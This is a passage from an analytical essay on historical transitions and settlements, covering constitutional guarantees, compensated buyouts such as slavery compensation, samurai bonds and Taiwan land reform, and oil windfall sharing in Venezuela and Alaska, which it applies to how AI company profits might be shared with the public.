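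According to Albertus and Menaldo, inequality in South Africa was higher after two decades of ANC government than at the end of apartheid. The Gini coefficient was above 63, the third highest in the world, and black South Africans earned on average a sixth as much as whites. They blame both the settlement and a new black elite that was more interested in protecting its own wealth than in spreading it.

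### What inherited constitutions do to redistribution

Two countries are too few to show whether guarantees generally keep societies unequal. Albertus and Menaldo examined all 122 transitions to democracy they could identify between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy inherited its constitution from the dictatorship. Of these 80, 26 later replaced the constitution entirely, and only 12 made major amendments that removed protections for the old elite. Albertus and Menaldo exclude South Africa because their definition of democracy requires a change of ruling party, and the ANC had never lost a national election.

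They then looked at government spending since 1950 and at social spending and progressive taxes since the 1970s, in up to 151 countries. Social spending here covers education, health and housing, and progressive taxes are those on income, profits and capital gains. They compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for worldwide trends, national income and several other factors. The differences below are in percentage points of GDP.

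| | Democracies with an inherited constitution, compared with other democracies | Democracies that amended an inherited constitution, compared with those that left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Total government spending** | 1.8 lower | 3.3 higher |
| **Social spending** | 0.5 lower | 3.8 higher |
| **Progressive taxes** | 0.6 lower | 2.2 higher |

Democracies with inherited constitutions redistributed no more than dictatorships and collected slightly less in progressive taxes. In an earlier article, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) used data from 1972 to 2008 and found that democracy was associated with more redistribution only where elites were politically weak during the transition, for instance because they faced revolutionary pressure.

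The pattern is clear, but the constitution may not be its only cause. An elite strong enough to write the constitution could probably also keep taxes low by other means, such as lobbying or owning newspapers. Albertus and Menaldo account for the type of dictatorship and the number of parties it tolerated, which partly answers this objection.

The results for amended constitutions raise another doubt. Amendment is associated with a rise in social spending much larger than the original gap, so in the same calculation, countries that amended their constitutions end up spending about two points of GDP more than democracies that never had an inherited one. If inherited constitutions only held spending down, amending them should not raise it above the level in those democracies. More likely, the movements strong enough to change the constitution also won higher spending directly. Albertus and Menaldo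 suggest something similar when they find the same overshoot in voting rights.

They also found that countries amended or replaced the constitution at about two and a half times the rate once the former dictator had died. An economic slump after the death made change even more likely, while a slump during the dictator's lifetime had no clear effect. Death has therefore worked much like an unwritten sunset clause. It would work less well with AI companies, because a company can outlive its founders and will keep defending its guarantees.

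### Were the guarantees worth it?

Di Palma (1990), in *To Craft Democracies*, asked whether modern transitions have a conservative social bias "without which they could not succeed". If they do, Chile and South Africa had to tolerate inequality to become democracies, and the alternative was continued dictatorship.

The case for granting guarantees is strongest in South Africa. About 14,000 people died in political violence between the start of the talks in mid-1990 and the election of April 1994, according to figures the Truth and Reconciliation Commission later cited. A longer struggle would probably have killed many more. The temporary guarantees went largely to people who could have wrecked the election, such as soldiers and police.

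In Chile the generals kept their weapons after 1990. Pinochet put troops on alert in 1990 and again in 1993, while the authorities were investigating payments the army had made to his son. This suggested that he could still do harm, and some protection for the military was probably unavoidable, although such guarantees did not prevent coups in other countries. But the regime added several guarantees after it had already lost the plebiscite and announced elections. Nobody can know whether Pinochet would have cancelled the handover if the opposition had refused a custom-made electoral system, but it seems less likely than if he had been threatened with prison.

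Guarantees also need not make inequality permanent. When Sweden became a democracy in 1911, its constitution gave the wealthy extra votes for the upper house, and its wealth was about as concentrated as that of France or Britain. It abolished the extra votes in 1921 and eventually became one of the most equal countries in the world. Overall, the evidence suggests that incumbents often needed some guarantees to give up power, but that they received more than they needed, and for much longer than necessary.

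### Which guarantees could expire?

Protected jobs, reserved seats and protected budgets are the easiest guarantees to make temporary. The fear behind them is greatest just after the handover, and an official whose job is safe for five years can use that time to retire or find other work. Electoral rules could expire too, if the original agreement sets the date. Chile's took 25 years to change because changing them required votes from the people who benefited from them.

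An amnesty that expired after ten years would be almost worthless to outgoing elites, because they could still be tried afterward. But an amnesty can carry conditions, as South Africa's did. AI companies might similarly receive protection from lawsuits over past conduct only if they fully disclosed it.

Property guarantees are harder to limit because owners care about income in the distant future. How much a temporary guarantee is worth to them depends on how heavily they discount that income. Suppose an asset earns a steady 10 a year for ever. If its owner treats money a year from now as worth 5% less than money today, a ten-year guarantee covers 39% of the asset's value. If the owner discounts at 15%, it covers 75%. But if that second owner expects profits to grow by 10% a year, the ten-year guarantee covers only 36%, because most of the value comes later. (The numbers are invented.)

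The owner of a data centre full of chips that will be obsolete in a few years might therefore be content with a ten-year promise not to raise taxes, but investors who expect an AI company to earn most of its profits in the 2040s would want a much longer one.

It also matters who will be stronger when a guarantee expires. The ANC grew stronger over time because winning the election let it gradually take over the state. With AI, the owners may gain strength instead, and they could then demand a renewal. Their guarantees should therefore lapse unless a large majority votes to extend them, while the public's share of the income should continue unless a large majority votes to end it. The high voting thresholds in Pinochet's constitution protected its arrangements for a long time, and a similar threshold could protect a dividend for citizens.

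## What happened when owners were paid to give up a privilege?

When Britain abolished slavery, Japan abolished samurai incomes and Taiwan carried out land reform, each government paid the owners for what they gave up. These buyouts were economic settlements and mostly not transitions to democracy, and Taiwan's took place under martial law. They are relevant here because they took wealth or privilege from organised owners, which the pacts in Spain, Chile and South Africa largely avoided.

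A buyout at the full market price does not redistribute wealth. A government that borrows 100 to buy shares worth 100 ends up with the shares and a debt of 100. The public gains financially only if owners accept less than the asset is worth, or if the asset later earns more than its price implied. In all three countries, owners accepted considerably less than their assets were worth.

### Britain buys out the slave owners

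Parliament banned the trade in enslaved people in 1807 but left slavery legal in the West Indies. The planters' lobby, known as the West India Interest, treated any attack on slavery as an attack on property. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) describes how the lobby's position weakened. Around 60,000 enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and news of the brutal suppression led to calls in the House of Commons for immediate emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished most of the tiny constituencies where planters had placed their allies. At the next election, voters elected more than 200 candidates who had pledged to end colonial slavery at once.

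The owners were still powerful enough to win compensation. According to History Hit, the government first proposed a loan of £15 million but soon replaced this with a grant of £20 million, without which the bill would probably have failed. HM Treasury (2018) puts the grant at about 40% of a year's government spending.

According to Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore lent £15 million of the compensation, and the government created the other £5 million as new public debt. A University College London project, described in REF 2021 (a national assessment of British research), has traced awards to 46,000 slave owners. About half of the money went to claimants in Britain, who included bankers and clergymen.

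The grant gave owners less than half the estimated value of the people they had enslaved. Officials valued an enslaved person in Mauritius at just under £70, but the colony's share of the grant came to about £31 per person. For the West Indies, *The Industrial Revolution* gives a total value of £43 million, more than twice the grant. Owners recovered part of the difference from the freed people themselves, who received no compensation. Under a system called "apprenticeship", freed adults had to go on working for their former owners without pay. The law allowed up to six years of this, but the system ended in August 1838, after four.

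Some people who helped run the compensation scheme also profited from it. John Rae Reid's firm owned plantations in the Virgin Islands, and Reid collected 936 awards worth £310,633 from the Bank of England, mostly for other owners, while serving as the Bank's deputy governor and then its governor. In Mauritius, James Blyth sat on the commission that determined how many people each owner held, while his brother in London collected 1,302 awards. A government that bought shares in AI companies would need valuers and brokers who understood the industry, and many of them would probably have similar conflicts of interest.

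### Japan turns stipends into bonds

Japan's samurai were a hereditary warrior class who lived on stipends from their lords, usually paid in rice. They made up 5% or 6% of the population, according to Sakeda and Akita in *The Samurai Disestablished*. A new government took power in the emperor's name in 1868, absorbed the lords' domains and had to pay the stipends itself. By 1876 the stipends cost the government about a third of its revenue, according to Nakamura in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*.

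By 1871, stipends had fallen by 38%. In December 1873 the government taxed what remained and offered people with smaller stipends six years' income to give them up, half in cash and half in bonds. It opened the offer to everyone the following year, and about 95,000 accepted. Many soon spent the money on ordinary living costs, so the government withdrew the offer in 1875. One former samurai, Abei Iwane, thought it wrong to live on "unearned income" and had to fight his local officials for permission to give up his stipend. Sakeda and Akita think the officials were probably trying to protect people like him.

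In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory, on these terms:

| Yearly stipend | People | Value of the bond | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old income, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 yen or more** | 519 | 5 to 7.5 years' income | 5% | 34–44% |
| **100 to 1,000 yen** | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 years' income | 6% | 46–74% |
| **10 to 100 yen** | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 years' income | 7% | 88–98% |
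| **Special terms, mostly for Satsuma** | 35,304 | 10 years' income | 10% | About 100% |

The annual cost to the state fell by about 35%, from 17.6 million yen to 11.5 million. Nakamura calculates that holders as a group were left with an income equal to about 42% of their 1869 stipends, and he considers the whole process close to abolition without compensation.

The lords, who were best able to organise resistance, got the best deal, and their followers bore most of the loss. The poorest had so little to begin with that even terms that look generous left them with bonds that paid too little to live on. The average bond in the third row was worth 415 yen and paid 29 yen a year, while a poor family needed at least 100. The average bond in the first row was worth more than 60,000 yen, and the greatest lords became some of the richest people in Japan. They pooled their bonds in a bank that paid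 them 10–12% a year, while fewer than one in ten former samurai ever owned bank shares. The lords had also done well in 1869, when they surrendered their domains but kept a tenth of the revenue as personal income, which in many cases was more than they had lived on before.

The Satsuma domain had helped bring the new government to power, and its samurai received most of the special 10% bonds. They rebelled anyway in 1877, led by Saigō Takamori, and the government needed most of the year to defeat them. Saigō had left the government in 1873 because it would not invade Korea. Before that he had enthusiastically supported an even more drastic plan to abolish stipends, so money hardly explains his rebellion. Samurai Archives' *Meiji period* points to the samurai's loss of their traditional posts and status, which no bond could make up for. Some AI founders may feel similarly about losing control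 of their companies, however good the price.

### Taiwan pays its landlords in rice and shares

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government fled to Taiwan with about a million soldiers and refugees. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, explain that the government turned to land reform because its leaders believed they had lost the mainland by losing the peasants' support. They also needed supporters in Taiwan, where their troops had killed thousands of people in 1947 while crushing an uprising led by the urban elite.

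In 1949 Taiwan's government capped farm rents at 37.5% of the harvest, down from an average of about 57%. In 1951 it began selling public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese owners, to the farmers who worked it. In 1953 it made landlords sell any rented land they held above a limit, which was about three hectares for average rice paddy.

The government paid landlords two and a half years' harvest for their land. A landlord would have collected that much in under four and a half years at the old average rent, and in just under seven at the capped rent. The cap had therefore reduced the land's value before the government bought it. Landlords received 70% of the price in bonds and 30% in shares of state companies, according to Taiwan Today. The government repaid the bonds over ten years with 4% interest. It made the payments in rice or sweet potatoes, which protected landlords from inflation.

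According to Taiwan Review, the government needed little money of its own because the tenants' instalments paid for the bonds. A tenant who repaid the price in equal instalments over ten years at 4% interest would hand over about 31% of each harvest, less than the capped rent, and would then own the land.

Kim and Wang describe both the bonds and the shares as undervalued. Established local families soon bought the shares and dominated the companies' boards, so few landlords became industrialists. The farmers kept their land more successfully, partly because the law stopped them from selling it for ten years unless they paid for it early. Russians who received vouchers in the 1990s had no such protection.

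Between 1950 and 1961, the share of Taiwan's farm households that rented all their land fell from 36.3% to 21.5%, and in the typical township the share that owned all their land doubled to 64%. Rice yields rose by more than 40%, and for decades scholars attributed much of the increase to land reform. Kim and Wang tested this by comparing about 250 townships, using differences in redistribution that local farming conditions had not caused. The sale of public land raised yields, probably because farmers on former sugar estates could plant a second rice crop, but it explains at most a sixth of the increase. The 1953 buyout had no measurable effect on yields. It may have created farms too small to support a family, and it pushed women out of farming and into factories. Taiwan is good evidence that a buyout can spread ownership without reducing output, but much weaker evidence that a buyout makes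 an economy grow.

The Nationalists could impose these terms because they had come from elsewhere and owed the local landlords almost nothing. Martial law made it dangerous to object. The Nationalists also had American money and advice, and a 1952 land survey that showed who owned what. They were slower to give up their own property. The state sugar company kept much of its land until American advisers pressed for a transfer, one of them by appealing directly to President Chiang Kai-shek. A government that owned shares in AI companies might be just as reluctant to hand them to its citizens.

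### The offer that American slave owners refused

In March 1862, during the Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln asked Congress to help pay for emancipation in any state that chose to end slavery gradually. He hoped to persuade the border states, which allowed slavery but had stayed in the Union. In a letter to a senator (Teaching American History, *Letter to James A. McDougal*), he calculated that paying $400 for each enslaved person in four of these states and the capital would cost $173 million, about as much as 87 days of war. One version of the plan would have allowed slavery to continue until 1882. Congress passed the resolution, but no state accepted.

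Lincoln tried again in July. In *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*, he warned that the war would destroy slavery by "mere friction and abrasion" and leave owners with nothing. Twenty of the congressmen turned him down two days later, in a letter catalogued under Calvert and Menzies (*Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*). They called $300 per enslaved person, the rate Congress had set for the capital, far too low for the owners but more than the Treasury could afford. They also did not believe the money would come, because the Senate had just voted down a first payment of $500,000. They were willing to consider an offer once Congress had provided the funds, but it never did. A Maryland newspaper reproduced by WHILBR, a local history site, had no doubt that a funded offer would have succeeded there.

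The same idea worked in Washington, D.C., where Congress could legislate directly. An act of April 1862 paid loyal owners up to $300 for each enslaved person and freed 2,989 people in the months that followed, according to the U.S. Senate. Elsewhere in the country, slavery ended by 1865 without payment to the owners.

Their refusal made more sense at the time than it does in hindsight. The economist Claudia Goldin put the market value of all enslaved people in 1860 at $2.7 billion, as Creative Loafing reports, which comes to about $680 each. An owner offered $400 for something worth $680 should accept only if the chance of losing it for nothing is above about 41%. In mid-1862 many owners thought their chances were better than that. (The sum leaves out the years of labour they would have kept under a gradual plan, and any doubt about whether Congress would pay.)

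British owners made a different calculation because Parliament could abolish slavery without their consent, and by 1833 it clearly meant to, so they were bargaining only over the price. Lincoln could only invite the states to act. The American price was also much higher. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Causes, Costs and Consequences*, the South's investment in enslaved people made up between 12% and 15% of all the wealth in the United States.

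Governments therefore need more than a fair offer. They have to settle on a price, identify the owners, find money the owners trust, and have enough power to make refusing worse than accepting. Taiwan's government had all of this and did not need the landlords' consent. Lincoln offered a reasonable price but had neither the money nor the legal power.

### Is it wrong to pay them?

The obvious objection is that these payments went to the wrong people. Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* points out that buying out the owners would not have compensated the people who had been wronged most. Beauvois notes in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* that people at the time saw the slave owner as the injured party. The most extreme case is Haiti, where enslaved people won their freedom in a revolution and France later made the new country compensate the former owners.

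Market prices for enslaved people also reflected what buyers could earn and left out what the people being sold had lost. Chicago Booth describes research estimating that slavery cost each enslaved person the equivalent of $420 a year, while the value it generated was only $60.

Lincoln defended compensation partly on the grounds that North and South shared the guilt for slavery. According to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*, he told a journalist that the whole country had accepted slaves as property for two hundred years, and asked whether the North could fairly change its mind and make the South bear the entire cost. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the cost between North and South, but it gives the enslaved no reason to accept that their owners should be paid and they should not.

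Beauvois finds that supporters of compensation argued both that it was just and that it was useful. The second argument is much more convincing. Like a ransom, a payment can be worth making because it frees people sooner and with less bloodshed, even though the recipient deserves none of it. By this reasoning, the government should pay owners no more than it must, and should also compensate the victims. Britain did not compensate the victims. It also probably did not need to impose apprenticeship, since owners lost the last two years of it without further payment and slavery did not return.

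### How far AI shareholders resemble these owners

Treating AI shareholders as the heirs of slave owners would be unfair, because they hold a legal stake in companies that sell a product, and many are ordinary savers whose pension funds bought the shares at full price. Some people have specific complaints, such as writers whose work companies used without permission to train models, but these are claims for damages against particular firms and do not show that owning the shares is wrong. The South African constitution requires courts to consider how an owner acquired property, which is a sensible way to separate such cases.

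Taiwan's landlords are a closer match for the owners of AI companies. They too lawfully owned something other people needed and earned a large income from it, and the state decided that more people should own it. Before buying their land, the government also changed its value through its own rules. A credible plan to tax AI profits would similarly lower share prices. But AI companies, unlike landlords, can move some of their most valuable assets abroad.

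AI shareholders also have different expectations from all the owners who sold in these cases. Samurai and British planters gave up privileges that were already losing political support. AI investors expect their shares to rise in value, so they have little reason to sell at a discount unless they fear heavy taxes or nationalisation. If the public has to pay full price, it gains only if AI turns out more profitable than the market expected, and it loses if the boom fades.

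That would still be useful as insurance, because people whose wages might disappear in a world of very profitable AI would own something that pays out in that world. The insurance is cheapest before investors are convinced that world is coming. By the time AI makes up as much of national wealth as slavery did in 1860, a government may be unable to afford it. Proposals for companies to give shares to the public would avoid the cost, but they depend on the owners' generosity.

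## What happens when a settlement rests on sharing a windfall?

A windfall is income far above what it takes to keep production going, such as oil revenue in a good decade. A government can share it without taking away anything people already have, which seems to avoid the expense of buying out owners. Venezuela's politicians built a democracy on oil revenue in 1958, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Both arrangements made sharing easy while money was plentiful, but neither gave ordinary people a secure claim to a share when money ran short.

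### Venezuela's pact of 1958

Venezuela's largest party, Acción Democrática (AD), first governed in the late 1940s, without sharing power. It quarrelled with the Church over schools, lost the confidence of business and gave rival parties no reason to defend it. The army overthrew it in 1948. General Marcos Pérez Jiménez then held power until January 1958, when many of his own officers turned against him and a general strike shut down Caracas.

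*Petroleum and Political Pacts* (Karl, 1982) describes how the party leaders avoided a repeat. AD, COPEI (the Christian Democratic party) and a third party, URD, signed the Punto Fijo Pact on 31 October 1958. They promised to respect the result of the coming election and to share ministries, state jobs and contracts whoever won. All the presidential candidates also signed a Minimum Programme, which settled the main economic questions before the vote.

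| Group | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **AD** | A chance to govern without another coup | Sharing posts with parties it could outvote |
| **COPEI and URD** | A part in government even after losing | The election result |
| **Business** | Subsidies, tariffs and no expropriation | Legal unions and a larger state |
| **Unions and peasants** | The right to organise, social programmes and land reform | Private ownership, with compensation for landowners |
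| **The Church** | More money and more independence from the state | Staying out of party politics |
| **The army** | Better pay and equipment, and no reckoning for its part in the dictatorship | Civilian rule |

Karl sums up the exchange between AD and business as "the right to rule for the right to make money". Oil revenue paid for both sides of it, allowing Venezuelan governments to charge companies the lowest taxes on the continent while supporting the highest wages and subsidising food. Even before the pact, the provisional government had spent $1.4 billion settling the dictator's debts to bankers and industrialists, although many of the contracts were corrupt. Because the money came from foreign oil buyers, Venezuela's leaders could put off the decision about who would lose, which Spain's negotiators had to make in the Moncloa Pacts.

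Other scholars think this gives oil too much credit. *Rearranging the Deck Chairs on the Titanic* (1997) quotes the political scientist Daniel Levine, who called it "false and misleading" to attribute the transition mainly to oil revenue, because the country had earned plenty of it since the 1920s. Dictators had spent most of that money. But Karl treats oil as necessary, not sufficient, so she and Levine disagree less than it seems. Oil made a generous bargain affordable, but politicians who remembered 1948 still had to negotiate it.

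The pact's signatories left out the Communists, who had helped found the underground alliance behind the general strike. AD's leader, Rómulo Betancourt, insisted on this because he thought their programme was too radical for the allies a party system needed. AD's own youth wing broke away in 1960 and later launched what Karl describes as the largest guerrilla movement in Latin America. The government defeated it. For a time, exclusion strengthened the pact, because a common enemy united the centre, the right and the United States behind AD.

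### When the oil money fell

By the early 1980s, opposition parties had taken office peacefully three times, but Karl was still worried. Pacts that assumed endless oil revenue "do not involve sacrifice", she wrote, so nobody had practised sharing a loss. The leaders who had learned to compromise in 1958 were also leaving politics, and economic growth was creating groups that the original deal did not represent.

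Oil exports earned Venezuela about $19 billion in 1981 and about $7 billion in 1986. The government had borrowed heavily during the boom, and savers began moving their money abroad. On 18 February 1983, known as Black Friday, the government gave up the fixed exchange rate of 4.30 bolívares to the dollar. This made Venezuela's many imports more expensive.

Carlos Andrés Pérez, who had been president during the boom of the 1970s, won the 1988 election partly because voters associated him with good times. Two weeks after taking office he announced that he would lift most price controls and raise the price of petrol. On 27 February 1989 bus fares jumped, and riots and looting spread through Caracas and other cities. Soldiers and police fired on people in poor neighbourhoods. The official death toll was 276, and some estimates are several times higher.

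The two main parties never recovered:

| Presidential election | Vote for AD and COPEI | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **1983** | 91% | Jaime Lusinchi (AD) |
| **1988** | 93% | Carlos Andrés Pérez (AD) |
| **1993** | 46% | Rafael Caldera, running against COPEI, which he had founded |
| **1998** | 11% | Hugo Chávez, with 56% |

Caldera had signed the Punto Fijo Pact himself. In 1998 Chávez, an army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, campaigned on ending the system the pact had created. Days before the vote, AD and COPEI abandoned their own candidates to back another opponent of Chávez, who received 11% of the vote under their party labels. Chávez won and replaced the constitution within a year of taking office.

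### Falling revenue, exclusion or corruption?

Falling revenue can't be the whole explanation, because the two parties did slightly better in 1988 than in 1983, even though revenue had been falling for years. Voters deserted them only after a government suddenly withdrew what people were used to receiving and killed many of those who protested.

Corruption and exclusion were there from the start, so they don't explain the timing either, but they help explain why voters rejected the whole system and not just the president. Benefits often came through a party. Caracas Chronicles' *The petrostate that was and the petrostate that is* (2003) describes young people in the oil town of Cabimas who joined AD to get a basketball court. They got it after a year or so, and the town began to call them "those adeco basketball players". Many of the urban poor had no such patron, and people who did had no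 legal claim to the benefits, so they had no recourse when the patron ran out of money.

Most plausibly, the fall in oil income made losses unavoidable, and exclusion and corruption meant that few people trusted the parties to share those losses fairly. Norway's oil income also fell in 1986 without threatening its democracy, though Norway was richer and its democracy was much older.

Hindsight may distort this history. *Recent Venezuelan Political Studies*, a review of seven books, notes that many of the writers who came to see oil and pacts as handicaps had once considered them blessings. Godoy argues that recent scholars misunderstand the decades before the collapse because they work backwards from it. Venezuela's democracy also lasted forty years, which is a long time for a new democracy.

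### Alaska protects the fund but not the dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which keeps politicians from spending some of the state's oil money. The Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) explains the rules. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenues must go into the fund, and the state may only invest this principal unless voters amend the constitution again. The legislature can spend the investment income.

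The dividend comes out of that income and rests on an ordinary law. Officials add up the fund's net income over the past five years, take 21% of the total, set aside half of that for dividends and divide it equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion every year, the five-year total would be $25 billion and the amount for dividends $2.625 billion, or about $4,200 each for 630,000 people. (The earnings are invented.)

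Averaging over five years and investing outside the oil industry kept the dividend from following the price of oil. The 1986 price collapse that hurt Venezuela also hit Alaska, but the dividend rose from $404 in 1985 to $556 in 1986 and $708 in 1987, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

The dividend also became very hard to cut. In a 1999 advisory referendum, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Barry Weingast's theory would predict such opposition when everyone receives the same payment.

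### The cut of 2016

Oil prices collapsed again after 2014. By then Alaska was producing about a quarter as much oil as at its 1988 peak. It had abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil revenue seemed enough to fund the state. The state now faced a deficit of more than $3 billion.

In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each resident received $1,022. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker said the veto was necessary to ensure future dividends. A state senator and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the law to transfer the money automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

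The court ruled against them in August 2017. The constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected politicians to weigh every use of public money each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding" with schools, roads and everything else.

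| Year | Dividend |
|---|---|
| **2015** | $2,072 |
| **2016** | $1,022 |
| **2017** | $1,100 |
| **2018** | $1,600 |
| **2019** | $1,606 |
| **2020** | $992 |
| **2021** | $1,114 |
| **2022** | $3,284 |
| **2023** | $1,312 |
| **2024** | $1,702 |
| **2025** | $1,000 |
| **2026** | $1,200 |

Weingast's theory explains this case less well. Voters noticed the cut and in 2018 elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore full dividends. The legislature hasn't paid the full amount in any year since, because it uses the fund's earnings to run the state. Voters could punish a governor, but that didn't give the state enough money for both full dividends and its budget.

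The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund was then worth $83 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so the payments came to less than 1% of it. The figures for the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026 include extra payments for energy costs. High oil prices helped pay for these in 2022 and 2026, so elections may not be the only reason for them.

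### Alaska's latest dispute

For 2026, Dunleavy's budget proposed a dividend of about $3,600 per person, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). A state House committee proposed about $3,800. Paying that much would have used up nearly half of the state's $3 billion emergency reserve and needed a three-quarters vote in both chambers, according to KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The House settled for $1,500, by 21 votes to 19, while the Senate's leaders wanted $1,000. The final dividend was $1,200, closer to the Senate's figure than the House's, and the last $200 came from oil prices pushed up by the Iran war (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

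*Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reported that Walker, running for governor again, suggested ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000 each. The state would have been buying out its citizens as owners. Someone who expected $1,000 a year for ever and discounted future money at 5% a year would value the dividend at $20,000, so $10,000 makes sense only to people who are impatient, plan to leave Alaska or expect further cuts. Years of dividend cuts had made the offer look better than it would have in 2015.

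The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the fund's section of the constitution. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the dividend, argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* against merging the protected principal with the spendable earnings as a change alone, because the state could then draw on the principal in bad years. Keithley would accept a merger if the constitution also limited state spending and reserved half of each year's withdrawal for residents. Residents would get about 29% less over the next decade than the old formula is due to pay, but they could count on the money. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider compromise that includes new revenue.

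Keithley also points out that cutting the dividend works like a tax that falls hardest on the poor. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but 0.5% of a $200,000 income. Both Alaska and Venezuela used oil money to keep taxes low, which left them with few other sources of revenue when oil income fell.

### A favour, a law and a right

Venezuelans depended on whichever politicians controlled the oil money. Alaskans have a better arrangement, an equal payment that doesn't depend on party membership, but the legislature can ignore the law behind it. Only the fund's principal has real protection, which shows that a society can keep a windfall safe for fifty years and still not guarantee anyone a share of the income.

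Alaska's cuts to its dividend have been peaceful, but that is only mildly reassuring because the dividend supplements wages and federal benefits, and few people live on it. Halving a dividend meant to replace wages would be much more dangerous, and could lead to something closer to the 1989 riots in Caracas.

Such a payment perhaps shouldn't be untouchable, because a legislature facing an epidemic or a war may have better uses for the money. Alaska's framers disliked reserved funds for this reason. A constitutional share could have a narrow emergency exception, for example one allowing cuts that lapse after a year unless a large majority renews them. That would probably balance protecting the payment with leaving room for emergencies better than Alaska's present rules do.

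### Sharing profits nobody can predict

Future AI profits are even harder to predict than oil revenue, so it matters whether a settlement promises people a fixed sum or a share of the profits. The invented example below assumes a country of 300 million people.

| Yearly AI profits | Cost of paying everyone $1,000, as a share of profits | What a 15% share would pay each person |
|---|---|---|
| **$200 billion** | 150% | $100 |
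| **$500 billion** | 60% | $250 |
| **$2 trillion** | 15% | $1,000 |
| **$20 trillion** | 1.5% | $10,000 |

A fixed sum becomes impossible to pay if profits are too low, and it leaves nearly all the gain with the owners if profits are very high. A percentage avoids both problems but can't guarantee anyone enough to live on. The state would have to make up the difference in bad years from other taxes, so abolishing those taxes during a boom would be unwise.

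A fund like Alaska's would steady the payments, but it takes a long time to build. If the country in the example saved its 15% of $2 trillion each year and spent 4% of the fund, the first annual payment would be $40 a person. After ten years, ignoring investment growth, the payment would be $400. People who lost their wages quickly would need most of the money at once, so a settlement might pay out most of the share directly at first and save more as profits grew.

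It is harder to decide what such a fund should own. Alaska's dividend survived the 1986 fall in oil prices because the fund had invested outside oil. An AI fund that diversified in the same way would be safer if the AI boom collapsed, but it would protect people less against losing wages to AI. Taxes on wages would still bring in money if AI disappointed, so there is a good case for keeping a large part of the fund in AI companies.

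## Why do some negotiations fail and some settlements collapse?

Venezuela's settlement lasted forty years, but Yemen's lasted less than three and Sudan's little more than two. Other negotiations never reach a settlement. A deal seems more likely when the opposition includes organisations that can hurt the rulers and control their own members, but these organisations can't stop someone with an army from breaking the deal later.

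### Forty-five attempts at a pact

Early studies of pacts focused on successful ones. Iakovlev (2023), in *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule*, also looked for failures. Iakovlev counted an attempt if rulers and opponents held at least one round of face-to-face talks about democracy during a major political crisis, in 1974 or later. Iakovlev excluded talks about civil war or independence and talks that a foreign power controlled.

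Of the 45 qualifying attempts, 29 produced a pact followed by democracy and seven produced a pact but no democracy. The other nine failed, meaning that one side did not deliver the main guarantees it had promised. A country counted as democratising if its score on a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy rose by at least 0.15 within three years.

The study's main method, qualitative comparative analysis, sorts cases by the combination of conditions they share and checks which combinations regularly go with success. Iakovlev used four conditions: whether a trade union took part, whether the Catholic Church did, whether the opposition had an established party, and whether a party or the military had run the old regime. The alternative was a regime built around one person or a "hybrid" regime that held unfair elections. Counting the cases in the study's tables gives these results:

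| Who negotiated | Attempts | Led to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| **A trade union took part** | 17 | 16 |
| **No union, but the Church or an established party faced a party or military regime** | 6 | 5 |
| **No union, Church or established party, facing a party or military regime** | 3 | 1 |
| **No union, facing a personal or hybrid regime** | 19 | 7 |

Talks led to democracy 94% of the time when a union was present and 46% of the time when none was. Iakovlev slightly overstates this result by calling a union's presence sufficient for democracy, since the study's tables list Sudan in 1985 as an exception. Of the 14 attempts the Church took part in, 12 led to democracy.

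These figures record only who took part in the negotiations, so they can miss groups that had influence from outside. Spain and South Africa both count as cases without a union, although Spain's communists could secure the support of the CCOO unions and South Africa's largest union federation was a formal ally of the ANC. The study may therefore understate how much organised labour mattered.

### A threat and a promise

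Iakovlev explains the pattern by what rulers need to believe about their opponents. Rulers have no reason to make a deal unless they expect to be worse off if they refuse. They must also expect the opposition to keep its side of the deal, for example by calling off protests and leaving former ministers alone.

An established trade union is unusually good at both putting pressure on a government and keeping its side of a deal. A strike damages the economy directly, and police can clear a square more easily than they can force people to work. A union that has survived a dictatorship usually has a long record of bargaining with the state, and its hierarchy lets leaders end a strike as well as start one. Parties may split or lose the first free election, but a union is likely to outlast the transition and can still punish a broken promise a few years later. A leaderless crowd may frighten a government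 just as much, but it has no one who can promise that the protests will stop.

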